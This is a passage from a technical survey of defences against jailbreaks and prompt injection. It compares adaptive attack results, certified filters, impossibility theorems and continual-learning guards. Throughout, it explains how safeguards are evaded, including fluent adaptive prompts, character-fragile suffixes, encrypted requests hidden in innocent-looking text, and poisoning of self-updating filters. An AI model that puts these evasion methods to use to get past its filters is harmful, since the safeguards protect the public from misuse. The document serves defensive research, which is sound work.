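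| Safeguard on Vicuna 7B | Plain harmful requests blocked (%) | Requests with one fixed suffix blocked (%) | Adaptive fluent prompts blocked (%) | Attack success of adaptive fluent prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 74 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 100 | 0 | 72 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 89 | 22 | 0 | 73 |
| Guard model | 98 | 98 | 96 | 3 |

The perplexity filter would have looked perfect if tested only on the fixed suffix, and the probe would have looked nearly as good as the guard model if tested only on plain requests. The probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, yet it stopped none of the adaptive prompts. On Llama 2 7B, the same kind of probe stopped 49% of them, so how well it worked depended on the model as well as the attack.

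The guard model, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters that classifies prompts and responses against a safety policy, did not collapse as the other defences generally did, which fits the case for filters that look for harm. But it was too slow to run on every candidate prompt, so the search only occasionally tested its best candidates against it, and the attacker got less feedback than it did from the faster defences. The result also depended on which adaptive attack was used. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to one in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, success against the guard model rose from 3% to 19%, although this attack had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

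Other guards have done worse. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports tests of Llama Guard 3 and a newer system called SafeHarbor against X-Teaming, an adaptive jailbreak attack. The attack succeeded on 50% of HarmBench requests with no defence, 39.9% with Llama Guard 3 and 35.2% with SafeHarbor. Each defence stopped some attacks, but at least 70% of those that would have worked still did.

Prompt injection researchers have gone further in testing defences against adaptive attackers, and their results depend heavily on how good the attacker is. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, an injection defence, 28.9% of the time. A basic adaptive attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time, while an attacker trained specifically against the defended model succeeded 94.0% of the time. A developer who ran only the basic adaptive attack could have claimed to pass an adaptive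 test that was easier than the fixed one.

The choice of test can also change which defence looks better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The method that did better against fixed attacks did worse against a trained attacker, which succeeded 57.4% of the time against that method and 37.0% against the other.

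Some newer injection defences have held up under adaptive attack. The trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD's own method. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the most effective of six adaptive attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time on one model and 5.0% on another. These results count against the view that every defence fails once the attacker can respond, but they come from the defences' developers, who have less reason than an outsider to keep searching after an attack fails.

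## Can a guarantee cover attacks nobody has thought of?

Unlike a failed search for attacks, a proof that covers every prompt in some set also covers the prompts nobody has written yet. An attacker can get around it only by using a prompt outside the set or breaking one of the proof's assumptions. But nobody has a usable definition of "every prompt that would get a harmful answer", so each published guarantee covers a narrower set, such as every prompt made by adding up to twenty tokens to a plain request.

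### Deleting tokens until the request shows

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed erase-and-check, which runs an ordinary safety filter on several versions of each prompt. Suppose an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

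With d = 20, that takes 21 checks, one for the full prompt and 20 for the shortened versions. If the suffix has 13 tokens, the thirteenth shortened version is exactly P. So if the filter flags P by itself, erase-and-check must flag P with the suffix attached. Averaged over any collection of harmful requests,

E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[filter(P)] for every α of at most d tokens,

where each function equals 1 when it flags the text and 0 otherwise. The suffix can be gibberish from GCG, fluent English, or the output of a search method that nobody has invented. Just 21 checks deal with all 10⁹⁴ or so possible suffixes of twenty tokens.

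A developer can measure the strength of this guarantee by running the filter on harmful requests with no attack added. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 such requests, and a small classifier trained for the task flagged all 120 in its test set. Those figures are also the guaranteed detection rates against suffixes of up to d tokens. Without the procedure, 12-token GCG suffixes reduced the small classifier's detection rate to zero.

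Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, independently each time, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors overlap because the versions of a prompt are so similar, and erase-and-check with Llama 2 still labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly.

The number of checks grows quickly when the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. If the added tokens form one block anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the procedure has to try removing every possible block of up to 20 tokens, which gives about 1,800 versions to check. If the tokens can be scattered freely, it has to check about 7 × 10²⁰ versions, one for each way of deleting up to 20 of the 100 tokens. At a million checks a second, that would take more than 20 million years. In Kumar and colleagues' tests of the scattered case, the time per prompt rose from 0.32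 seconds for two tokens to 28.11 seconds for six.

More computing power would not extend the guarantee to a role-play or a translation, because deleting words from either would not uncover a plain request. Pratap and colleagues write that "the certificate is silent" for attacks outside the assumed form. When they tried erase-and-check on fluent jailbreaks, the average attack success rate was 13.16% whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, almost the same as with no defence.

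### Voting on damaged copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits the fragility of GCG suffixes. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge decides which responses are jailbreaks, and the system returns a response that matches the majority verdict.

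If each damaged copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, independently of the others, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ (t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Take 11 copies with α = 0.7. The defence succeeds if at least six of them fail to jailbreak the model. The terms for six to eleven failures are 0.132, 0.220, 0.257, 0.200, 0.093 and 0.020, which add up to 0.922. Voting has raised the protection from 70% to about 92%. But it makes things worse when α is below one half. At α = 0.4, eleven copies protect only 25% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy.

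To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak works until at least k of the suffix's characters are changed. Calculating α then only requires counting characters. Their average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, so changing 10% of the prompt alters about nine characters of the suffix. A suffix that stops working after five changes will nearly always fail, while one that still works after eleven will usually get through.

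Erase-and-check's guarantee depends on the form of an attack, which a developer can specify in advance, whereas SmoothLLM's depends on how an attack behaves when some of its characters are changed, which nobody can know before seeing it. A model can still understand a role-play prompt with a few typing errors. SmoothLLM nearly eliminated GCG's success on Vicuna and GPT-4 but only halved PAIR's. In the tests by Pratap and colleagues, the attack success rate on one model, Phi-4, rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. The defence also multiplies the computation by N and impairs ordinary answers. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

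### Weaker assumptions about fragility

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the k-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that attack success decays gradually as more characters change. For GCG on Llama 2, the curve

success after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

fitted the results. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters of the suffix have changed. If a developer accepts ε = 0.05, the curve gives k = 6, and they calculate that ten copies are typically enough for a 95% chance of stopping the attack.

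This guarantee is more realistic but also more attack-specific, because the curve comes from known attacks. PAIR would need a larger k, and an unseen attack might follow a different curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the defence.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, leave fragility out of their main theorem. Their system damages each copy, rewrites it as normal text, and then takes the vote. The vote fails with probability at most ε whenever

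α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N ).

For 11 copies and ε = 0.05, α has to be at least 0.87, although the exact binomial formula requires only about 0.73. The theorem applies to any attack, provided that the model refuses most of the altered copies, but the developer doesn't know whether it will do so for a new attack. To link α to the amount of damage q, the paper assumes that α rises by at least Lq for some constant L. It calls L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz condition limits how fast a quantity can change and doesn't guarantee any change. For a role-play that keeps its meaning through damage and paraphrase, L could be close to zero, and then no amount of damage would be enough to raise α to the required level.

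*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a limit on the number of tokens the attacker can edit. Its method runs a safety classifier on many random samples of the user's tokens and takes a majority vote. An edited token can affect only the samples that include it. Suppose the text has 100 tokens, each sample keeps ten, and the attacker edits five. The chance that a sample misses all five is C(95, 10) / C(100, 10), or about 58%. The attacker can therefore change at most 42% of the votes, so a verdict that had at least 92% of the votes before the edits will stand. With ten edits, only 33% of samples would be untouched, and the attacker could overturn even a unanimous verdict.

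The condition printed in the paper is less strict than this. It would certify a bare majority in the five-edit example, which looks like a mistake because the attacker controls 42% of the votes. Keeping fewer tokens in each sample would let the guarantee cover more edits, but the classifier would have to judge the request from less of its text. Even then, rewording a request changes most of its tokens, which is more edits than the method can certify.

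### A theorem about an unknown attacker

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), which Nasr and colleagues later broke 98% of the time, comes with a theorem that explicitly refers to unknown attackers. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) describes a search for a 20-token string that the system adds after the user's text to make refusal more likely. The search alternates between choosing the jailbreak that works best against the current string and adjusting the string to restore refusal.

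Let B be the benefit of the defence, meaning the drop in attack success. The developer trains against a known attacker on n requests. The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

B(new requests, unknown attacker) ≥ B(training requests, known attacker) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) + n · p,

where p is the probability that the unknown attacker is stronger than the known one on a given request. The square root allows for the limited number of training requests. With the 25 that Zhou and colleagues used and δ = 0.05, it comes to 0.24.

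The sign of the last term is surprising because the bound, as printed, improves as the unknown attacker becomes more likely to be the stronger one, while the accompanying text states that the defence may then degrade. With n = 25 and p = 0.2, the last term is 5, so the theorem would imply an impossible fall in attack success of more than 400 percentage points.

The cause seems to be the definition of B, which compares the undefended model under the unknown attacker with the defended model under the known one. A stronger unknown attacker makes the undefended model look worse, so the apparent benefit grows, even though B never measures the defended model against that attacker. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about unseen attacks. A version with a minus sign would at least agree with the text, but a developer would still need to know p. Dai and colleagues' variation bound has the same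 problem because it depends on the unseen attack.

In the paper's experiments, RPO reduced the success of some unseen attacks, though unevenly. The success rate of TAP, which was not used in training, fell from 53.6% to 37.2% on Vicuna but only from 37.6% to 35.8% on GPT-4. PAIR was used in training, and its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 50% to 6% on one benchmark but only from 33.8% to 31.2% on HarmBench, which includes kinds of request absent from the training.

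### Models that no outside filter can protect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient prompt filter can work. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt. The prompt is written by a program that uses random numbers to pick each word. The attacker replaces those numbers with an encrypted version of the request, which looks just as random, so the prompt reads like anything else the program writes. A model that contains a copy of the program can work backwards from the words to the numbers and recover the encrypted request.

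The key to the message is the answer to a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set number of steps and that extra processors can't speed up. Solving the standard puzzle means squaring a number r t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The sender, who made n by multiplying two primes, has a shortcut. If n = 77 = 7 × 11, r = 2 and t = 10, everyone else has to square ten times to get the answer, 16. The sender can use the primes to reduce the exponent from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 at once. With much larger numbers, the model has time to solve the puzzle and read the message, but a filter that runs for less time does not.

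The theorem has three main premises: time-lock puzzles exist (a standard assumption in cryptography), the filter runs much faster than the model, and the filter works from outside the model. Ball and colleagues justify limiting the filter this way by arguing that a developer with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that matches the model's computing power, or a probe that reads the model's internal representations, like the one in Anthropic's final system.

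The third premise, that the model looks for hidden messages and acts on them, is the most restrictive. The theorem shows that such a model could exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that theoretical weaknesses tend to become practical, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which used a flaw that had once seemed artificial. Two further theorems cover filters with much more computing time, but they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to have a public key that the attacker uses.

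So no general method can make an arbitrary, untrusted model safe by testing its behaviour and filtering its prompts. The theorem doesn't cover a developer who trained the model and can look inside it, and it leaves open how well a filter could protect any particular chatbot. Ciphers resemble the theorem's construction in a milder, practical form, because they also use messages that the model can decode and the filter can't.

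Smoothing defences, which rewrite the prompt, are not guaranteed to work either. Ball and colleagues show that if text can be watermarked so that the mark survives a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide a request that survives the same edits. This again requires a specially built model, as well as a provably robust watermark, which they describe as beyond the current state of the art.

Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters covers even filters that run for longer than the model. For any model, there is a second model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's safe ones. The result depends on that definition, under which an output is harmful because of a message locked inside it that no efficient filter can open. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is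 easy to recognise. Their example of the hard case is a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. A usable recipe for a nerve agent is closer to the easy case, as long as it is in a form an expert could recognise.

A short list of secrets is even easier to protect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that searched each response for known secret values. None leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually broke. The filter worked because it had only a few strings to look for. But it would miss a secret spelled backwards, and harmful instructions can take far more forms than a password can.

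### More disguises than a defender can study

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, treat jailbreaking as a game between an attacker with many disguises and a defender with a limited budget. The attacker has a harmful aim i, drawn with probability p(i), and hides it by combining k "skills", such as role-play, metaphor or a rare language. The defender divides a total effort c among pairs of aims and combinations. If r(i, t) is the effort spent on combination t for aim i, the chance of stopping combination s is

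a(i, s) = min( 1, Σ over t of T(t → s) · r(i, t) ),

where T(t → s) measures how much work on t helps against s. The attacker knows the defender's weak points and picks the combination with the lowest a(i, s).

The best-known result of the paper assumes that T(t → s) is zero unless t and s are the same, so that work on one combination is useless against every other. If there are K combinations, the attacker then succeeds with probability

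1 − (c / K) · max p(i).

Suppose there is one harmful aim, the attacker knows ten skills and the defender has ten units of effort.

| Skills combined in each attack | Possible combinations | Attack success with no transfer (%) | Attack success with full transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 78 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 92 | 0 |

In the last column, work on any one combination helps equally against all the others, so a single unit of effort is enough. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on the assumption about transfer. Real defences such as MixAT fall in between, so an attacker who can combine techniques still has an advantage.

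The basic game also gives the attacker full value for any request that gets past the defence. In practice, adding more disguises tends to make the answer worse, and Wu and colleagues account for this in an extended version. They rule out covering the disguises one at a time on a fixed budget, but their theorem does not apply to a defence that generalises.

They also prove that the defender can remove the attacker's advantage by misleading the attacker. The system appears to accept some malicious requests but gives harmless, useless answers. The attacker concludes that those disguises work and concentrates on them, so the defender knows where to focus. In the example above, attack success falls to zero however many skills the attacker combines. The proof assumes that the attacker can't tell a useless answer from a real one, which may hold for a novice asking about chemistry but not for someone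 who can run the code the model has written. The system also has to recognise a request as malicious before it can mislead the attacker, and it will mislead an honest user if it mistakes their request for a malicious one.

### Restricting what text can cause

Some designs obtain a guarantee by limiting what a piece of text can make the system do, so they do not need to recognise attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one such design, CaMeL, in 2025, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls it a strong defence against prompt injection. In CaMeL, one language model plans what to do without ever seeing what the tools return, while a second, quarantined model reads that untrusted material but makes no decisions.

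Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the time of a meeting in an email and add it to the calendar. The planner sees only the user's request and writes a plan to fetch the email, extract the time and create the calendar entry. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a time. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the plan has no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one. This is true however the instruction is worded, so the protection extends to injections nobody has thought of.

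A second layer limits where data can go. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes it as a policy that checks each tool call based on where the data came from. A sandbox that allows the assistant to send email can't distinguish a legitimate message from one that leaks a secret, but this kind of policy can block sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted document.

The guarantee does not cover false information that leaves the plan unchanged. If an email gives the wrong time for the meeting, the wrong time will go in the calendar. The guarantee also depends on the policies and on the program that enforces them. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features inherited from Python prevent strong guarantees about how information flows.

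None of this helps much when the user is the attacker. CaMeL's separation works because the system takes instructions from the user's request but not from other sources, such as emails. In a jailbreak, the harmful instruction is the user's request, so it goes straight to the planner, which is designed to carry it out. The attacker may not need any tools either. If they want a recipe the model learnt in training, the only data flow is from the model to the user, which is how a chatbot normally works. Policies can still stop a malicious user from reading another customer's records, because that restriction doesn't depend on who wrote the request.

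Treating the user's text as untrusted too would leave the planner with no source of instructions. The developer could instead write a fixed list of instructions for users to choose from. A bank's assistant that can only report a balance, list recent payments or block a card will not explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the customer types. This guarantee holds against every possible prompt, but only because the assistant can no longer answer open-ended questions.

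## When is it better to learn from known attacks?

A chatbot that answers open-ended questions can't have the kind of guarantee that a fixed menu of instructions provides, so some attacks will succeed. Developers can learn something about what attackers do from each successful attack, but attack-agnostic defences don't use that information. Ignoring it makes sense if new attacks have little in common with old ones, or if the damage happens before anyone can learn from the attack. Otherwise, a developer may do better to study known attacks closely and fix each weakness soon after it is discovered.

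### Are new jailbreaks made of old parts?

Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, argue that new jailbreaks are largely recombinations of tricks from earlier ones. They used language models to extract "skills" from 32 papers on jailbreak attacks, a skill being a reusable trick such as giving the model a character to play. This produced 16,901 skills, which the team compressed into a dictionary of about 397. The compression represents each skill as a weighted sum of dictionary entries,

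z ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₃₉₇d₃₉₇,

where z is a list of numbers that describes the skill, the d's are the entries, and nearly all the weights are zero.

The team then set a cutoff of 15 August 2024 and tried to rebuild later attacks from skills that had appeared before it. About five to seven earlier skills were typically enough. The dictionary explained later attacks better as it covered more of the earlier skills, while the number of new skills levelled off.

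If attackers mostly recombine old skills, a developer should train on combinations of those skills. Training against a single attack, as R2D2 does with GCG, leaves most combinations uncovered. Dabas and colleagues therefore trained models on many different mixtures of skills. They report substantially better protection against attacks not seen in training, including multi-turn ones, with little over-refusal. Adding more examples of the same skills did not help as much as covering more skills.

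The levelling-off could mean that attackers are running out of ideas, or that published papers resemble one another. The second explanation must account for some of it. The papers average 528 skills each, surely more than the number of distinct ideas in any of them, so much of the repetition was probably within papers. Researchers also read each other's work, attack the same few models and reuse the same lists of harmful requests. Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to keep using it also has no reason to publish it.

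Tests of real defences offer some further evidence. Familiar tricks beat Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025 and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. But these attackers knew the published methods too, and they did not need to invent new ones while the old ones still worked.

New attack skills can also become possible as models gain abilities. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers, which works only on a model that can read a very long prompt. Base64 attacks need a model that can decode them. A plateau among attacks on models from 2023 and 2024 is therefore weak evidence about attacks on later, more capable models.

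Rebuilding an attack after the fact is also much easier than anticipating it. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five skills from 397, and about 290 trillion ways to choose seven. No developer can train on more than a tiny fraction of these, so the method depends on protection carrying over from the combinations in training to the rest. The outcome of Wu and colleagues' game depended on the same assumption. The training results suggest that a good deal of protection does carry over, at least to other published attacks.

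### One example, a thousand variants

A developer who can't foresee an attack may still be able to block it soon after it first succeeds. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from one successful jailbreak for each of six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers, many-shot jailbreaking and a multi-turn attack called Crescendo.

The defender then has a language model summarise the strategy in the example and write new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. The paper calls this jailbreak proliferation. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 such prompts per strategy and used them, together with ordinary conversations, to fine-tune an input filter. They set the filter's threshold so that the system refused about as many prompts as before.

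They tested the updated filter on the same strategies with new requests, and on altered versions of the strategies. For example, they tested a filter trained on one kind of cipher against another kind. Averaged over three models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about once in 500 tries in its original form and once in 31 when altered. Even so, if tries are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts with the altered version has a 96% chance of at least one success.

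When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the six observed examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both test sets. Training on the full set of generated variants cut that to about 1.3%. A simpler method had a language model write text patterns to block. It did nearly as well as fine-tuning when attacks used the original strategies, but much worse when the strategies were altered.

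The defender had seen an example of every strategy in the test, so the results measure how well a filter blocks known strategies, not how well it would have blocked them beforehand. The researchers also chose the alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the prompt until it got through. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design strategies to exploit it.

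Learning from known attacks depends on somebody noticing successful jailbreaks afterwards. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer once the user has it, even though the system couldn't do so in time to block it. This is plausible when thorough checks are too slow or expensive to run on every answer before it is sent, since a large model or a human reviewer can study the conversation later. It is less plausible when the attacker has disguised the answer, because a reviewer who sees only a conversation about gardening may not realise that the plants stand for chemicals.

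Discovering an attack can also take much longer than fixing it. If a team takes 30 days to discover an attack and 90 hours to fix it, cutting the fix to 16 hours shortens the total exposure by only about 9%. That team would gain more from better monitoring or a larger bounty for reported jailbreaks than from faster training.

### Resilience as a goal

Sihui Dai, the first author of the variation bound, later came to a similar view. In *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) note that the best image classifier in an earlier benchmark withstood its worst-case attack only 3.3% of the time. They doubt that any fixed model will do well against every future attack, and propose that developers aim for resilience, the ability to recover. They list jailbreaking as one application.

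Their definition uses two limits on error, δ_k for known attacks and a looser δ_u for new ones. A resilient defence has to meet four conditions:

- Its error on attacks seen before stays below δ_k.
- Its error on a new attack stays below δ_u from the moment the attack appears.
- Within a time Δt, an update brings the error on the new attack below δ_k as well.
- The model stays accurate on ordinary inputs throughout.

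A developer might, for example, accept a 5% success rate for known attacks and 30% for new ones, and allow 24 hours for the repair. Because the definition still requires some protection against new attacks, a model that fails completely against them until its next update isn't resilient, however fast the update comes.

A defender who learns from live attacks sees inputs without labels and may have only a few examples of a new attack. Training on the new attack can weaken protection against old ones. An attacker who knows that the system learns from its traffic can also poison it with inputs chosen to make it worse, such as harmless requests made to look like attacks so that the filter learns to block ordinary users.

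Dai, Xiang and colleagues also define an easier version of the problem, in which the defender learns how the attack works instead of just seeing examples. This happens when a research group publishes a method or the company's own security team finds one. The defender can then generate correctly labelled examples, which removes the danger of poisoning from live traffic. Peng and colleagues' proliferation step falls between the two versions, because a language model has to work out the method from an example.

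### Guards that keep learning

The best evidence from a working system comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates a small filter model that screens its customers' traffic. Staff confirm that a new threat is getting through and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, check them, and favour the ones the current filter gets wrong. Retraining takes six hours. The whole round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did most of the work.

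The team released six successive updates, three for new jailbreak techniques and three for kinds of harm that the filter had not covered. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the filter misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones.

| New threat, in order of arrival | Original filter | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
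| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each update fixed the threat it targeted, and later updates did not undo the fix. But the updates did little against threats that had not yet been targeted. After five rounds, including two on other jailbreak techniques, the score for mathematical disguises had risen by only about 11 points. This is evidence against the idea that learning from old attacks protects against new ones, although Sangfor trained on one technique at a time, whereas Dabas and colleagues recommend training on combinations.

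The final filter did protect against new versions of the same technique. It scored between 92 and 97 on published attacks that used classical Chinese, role-play or mathematics and that it had not been trained on.

Known attacks also helped reduce over-refusal. The original filter caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Training on both kinds cut false alarms to 1.7% and left the detection rate almost unchanged. A detector that flags unfamiliar forms would have needed examples to make this correction, because it has no other evidence that most people who ask for role-play want a story.

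Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a little-used language, and staff had to take over. It failed because the models that generate its training data write such languages badly. The system also handles only single requests or exchanges, so its results provide no evidence about multi-turn attacks.

Sangfor relies on people to confirm new threats, but a guard could trigger its own updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small filter that flags prompts unlike its training data, then updates a few of its parameters on them. It measures unfamiliarity by Mahalanobis distance, as RTV does. The filter caught 95.5% of jailbreaks absent from its training, and needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against each one. After the last update, it still had an F1 score of 85 on familiar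 prompts. However, its training included some jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar prompts.

A guard of this kind can learn only from what it flags. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats, it never flagged the two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked like ordinary text. Its F1 on false claims about territory stayed at 18.8. The comparison is a little unfair to AdaptiveGuard, because Yang and colleagues designed it to find jailbreaks, not new categories of harm. But an attacker who can make a jailbreak look ordinary would presumably evade it in the same way.

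Other guards store past attacks in a memory. In *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (2025), Leng, Zhang and Zhang describe a system that compares the hidden states of each new prompt with those of stored attacks and harmless prompts. Two language-model agents then simulate a response and check the verdict, and the system adds the result to its memory. Its accuracy on three benchmarks rose over ten rounds of attacks, but stayed roughly flat when the team switched off memory updates.

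The memory's contribution is less clear in the main experiment. The system's average detection rate over six attacks ranged from about 70% on Llama 2 7B to 93% on Mistral 7B. It caught 92% of requests translated into Zulu on Mistral but only 19% on Llama 2. When Leng and colleagues removed the comparison with stored prompts on Llama 2, the average rose from 70% to 71%. The comparison helped against PAIR but made detection of Base64 prompts worse. Most of the system's success there seems to have come from the agents, which check each response with or without a memory.

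*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that replaces a suspicious request with safer instructions for the main model. The guard was trained by revising its instructions after failures, using two attacks, GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, against one model. It then did well against other attacks and on other models. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, it cut PAIR's success rate from 30.6% to 6.3% and TAP's from 29.1% to 10.3%. When AutoDAN-Turbo could revise its attacks against the defended system up to 20 times, it succeeded between 5.6% and 11.3% of the time on four open models, compared with 30.5% to 45.3% without the defence.

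Despite its name, the guard did not evolve during these tests, because Li and colleagues froze it and did not let it consult its stored experience. The results are therefore evidence that training on two attacks can protect against others, which supports learning from known attacks. They don't show how well the guard would work if it kept learning from real users. The adaptive test also used one of the two attacks the guard had trained on.

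### Four kinds of misuse

Which approach works better depends on how many attempts come before the repair and how many come after it. Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time against an ordinary model, 25% of the time against one with an attack-agnostic defence, and 2% of the time once the developer has trained a filter on it. With n attempts before the repair and m after it, the expected number of successes is

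p · n + 0.02 · m,

where p is 0.5 or 0.25, depending on whether the model has the attack-agnostic defence.

Quick response works well against repeated low-level misuse, such as writing scam emails. If there are 10,000 attempts and the repair comes after the first 500, the expected number of successes is 440, with 250 before the repair and 190 after it. With an attack-agnostic defence and no repair, it is 2,500. The early successes do some damage, but the developer can learn from each one. The developer also gets another chance to notice a jailbreak when people try it on something trivial before using it for something serious.

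If a single misuse does irreversible harm, repairing the defence afterwards is too late, and only the defence already in place can lower the risk. Peng and colleagues accept that a quick response may be inadequate when one harmful answer can do great damage.

Great damage can take time, however. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep the risk low. Their imaginary developer retrains its safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours and allows itself a month to bring a rising risk under control, if necessary by restricting access to the model. They assume that a novice would need at least two weeks of work to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak that nobody can block appears suddenly, but the risk takes three months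 to exceed the acceptable level, so a month is enough time to respond.

The three-month figure comes from example numbers, and Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such cases as an open problem. Whether quick response works therefore depends more on how long an attacker needs to keep using the model than on how bad the result would be. A developer has many chances to intervene in a project that needs hundreds of answers over several months, but very few when the model can write a piece of malware in an afternoon.

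Attackers whom nobody observes never trigger a repair, so every attempt they make counts towards n. Clymer and colleagues' developer tries to shrink this group by paying people who report jailbreaks and by buying jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them. That would find jailbreaks that people sell or share, but not one that a skilled group keeps to itself. Sangfor's automatic search for new kinds of harm has a similar limit, because it passes a cluster of unusual conversations to staff only if the cluster contains at least 30. Someone who needs only ten conversations could stay below that number indefinitely.

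The claim that new attacks recombine old skills matters most when attackers keep their methods secret. If secret attacks are built from the same parts as published ones, training on combinations of those parts offers some protection against them. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on defences that don't depend on knowing the attack. The papers that Dabas and colleagues studied can't show which is true, because they cover only published attacks.

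The last case is a model that anyone can download. Its developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old one, and an attacker will keep using whichever copy is easiest to break, so quick response doesn't protect copies already downloaded. An attack-agnostic defence in the weights at least comes with every copy, but its protection may not last. Chua and colleagues found that about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo their defence. A company that runs a downloaded model as a service can also put a filter in front of the model and update that filter as often as it likes.

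### Using both

The two approaches reduce different parts of the total number of successful attacks, so a developer can add their benefits. In the example with 10,000 attempts, an attack-agnostic defence halves the successes before the repair from 250 to 125, which lowers the total from 440 to 315. The defence also protects against attackers the developer never notices.

Work on image classifiers suggests that a model can have both without one undermining the other. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, first confirmed that fine-tuning on a new attack weakens protection against earlier ones. They then proved a bound on the difference in loss between any two attacks. Leaving aside a term for the limited sample, the bound is

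L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (average of D₁ + D₂),

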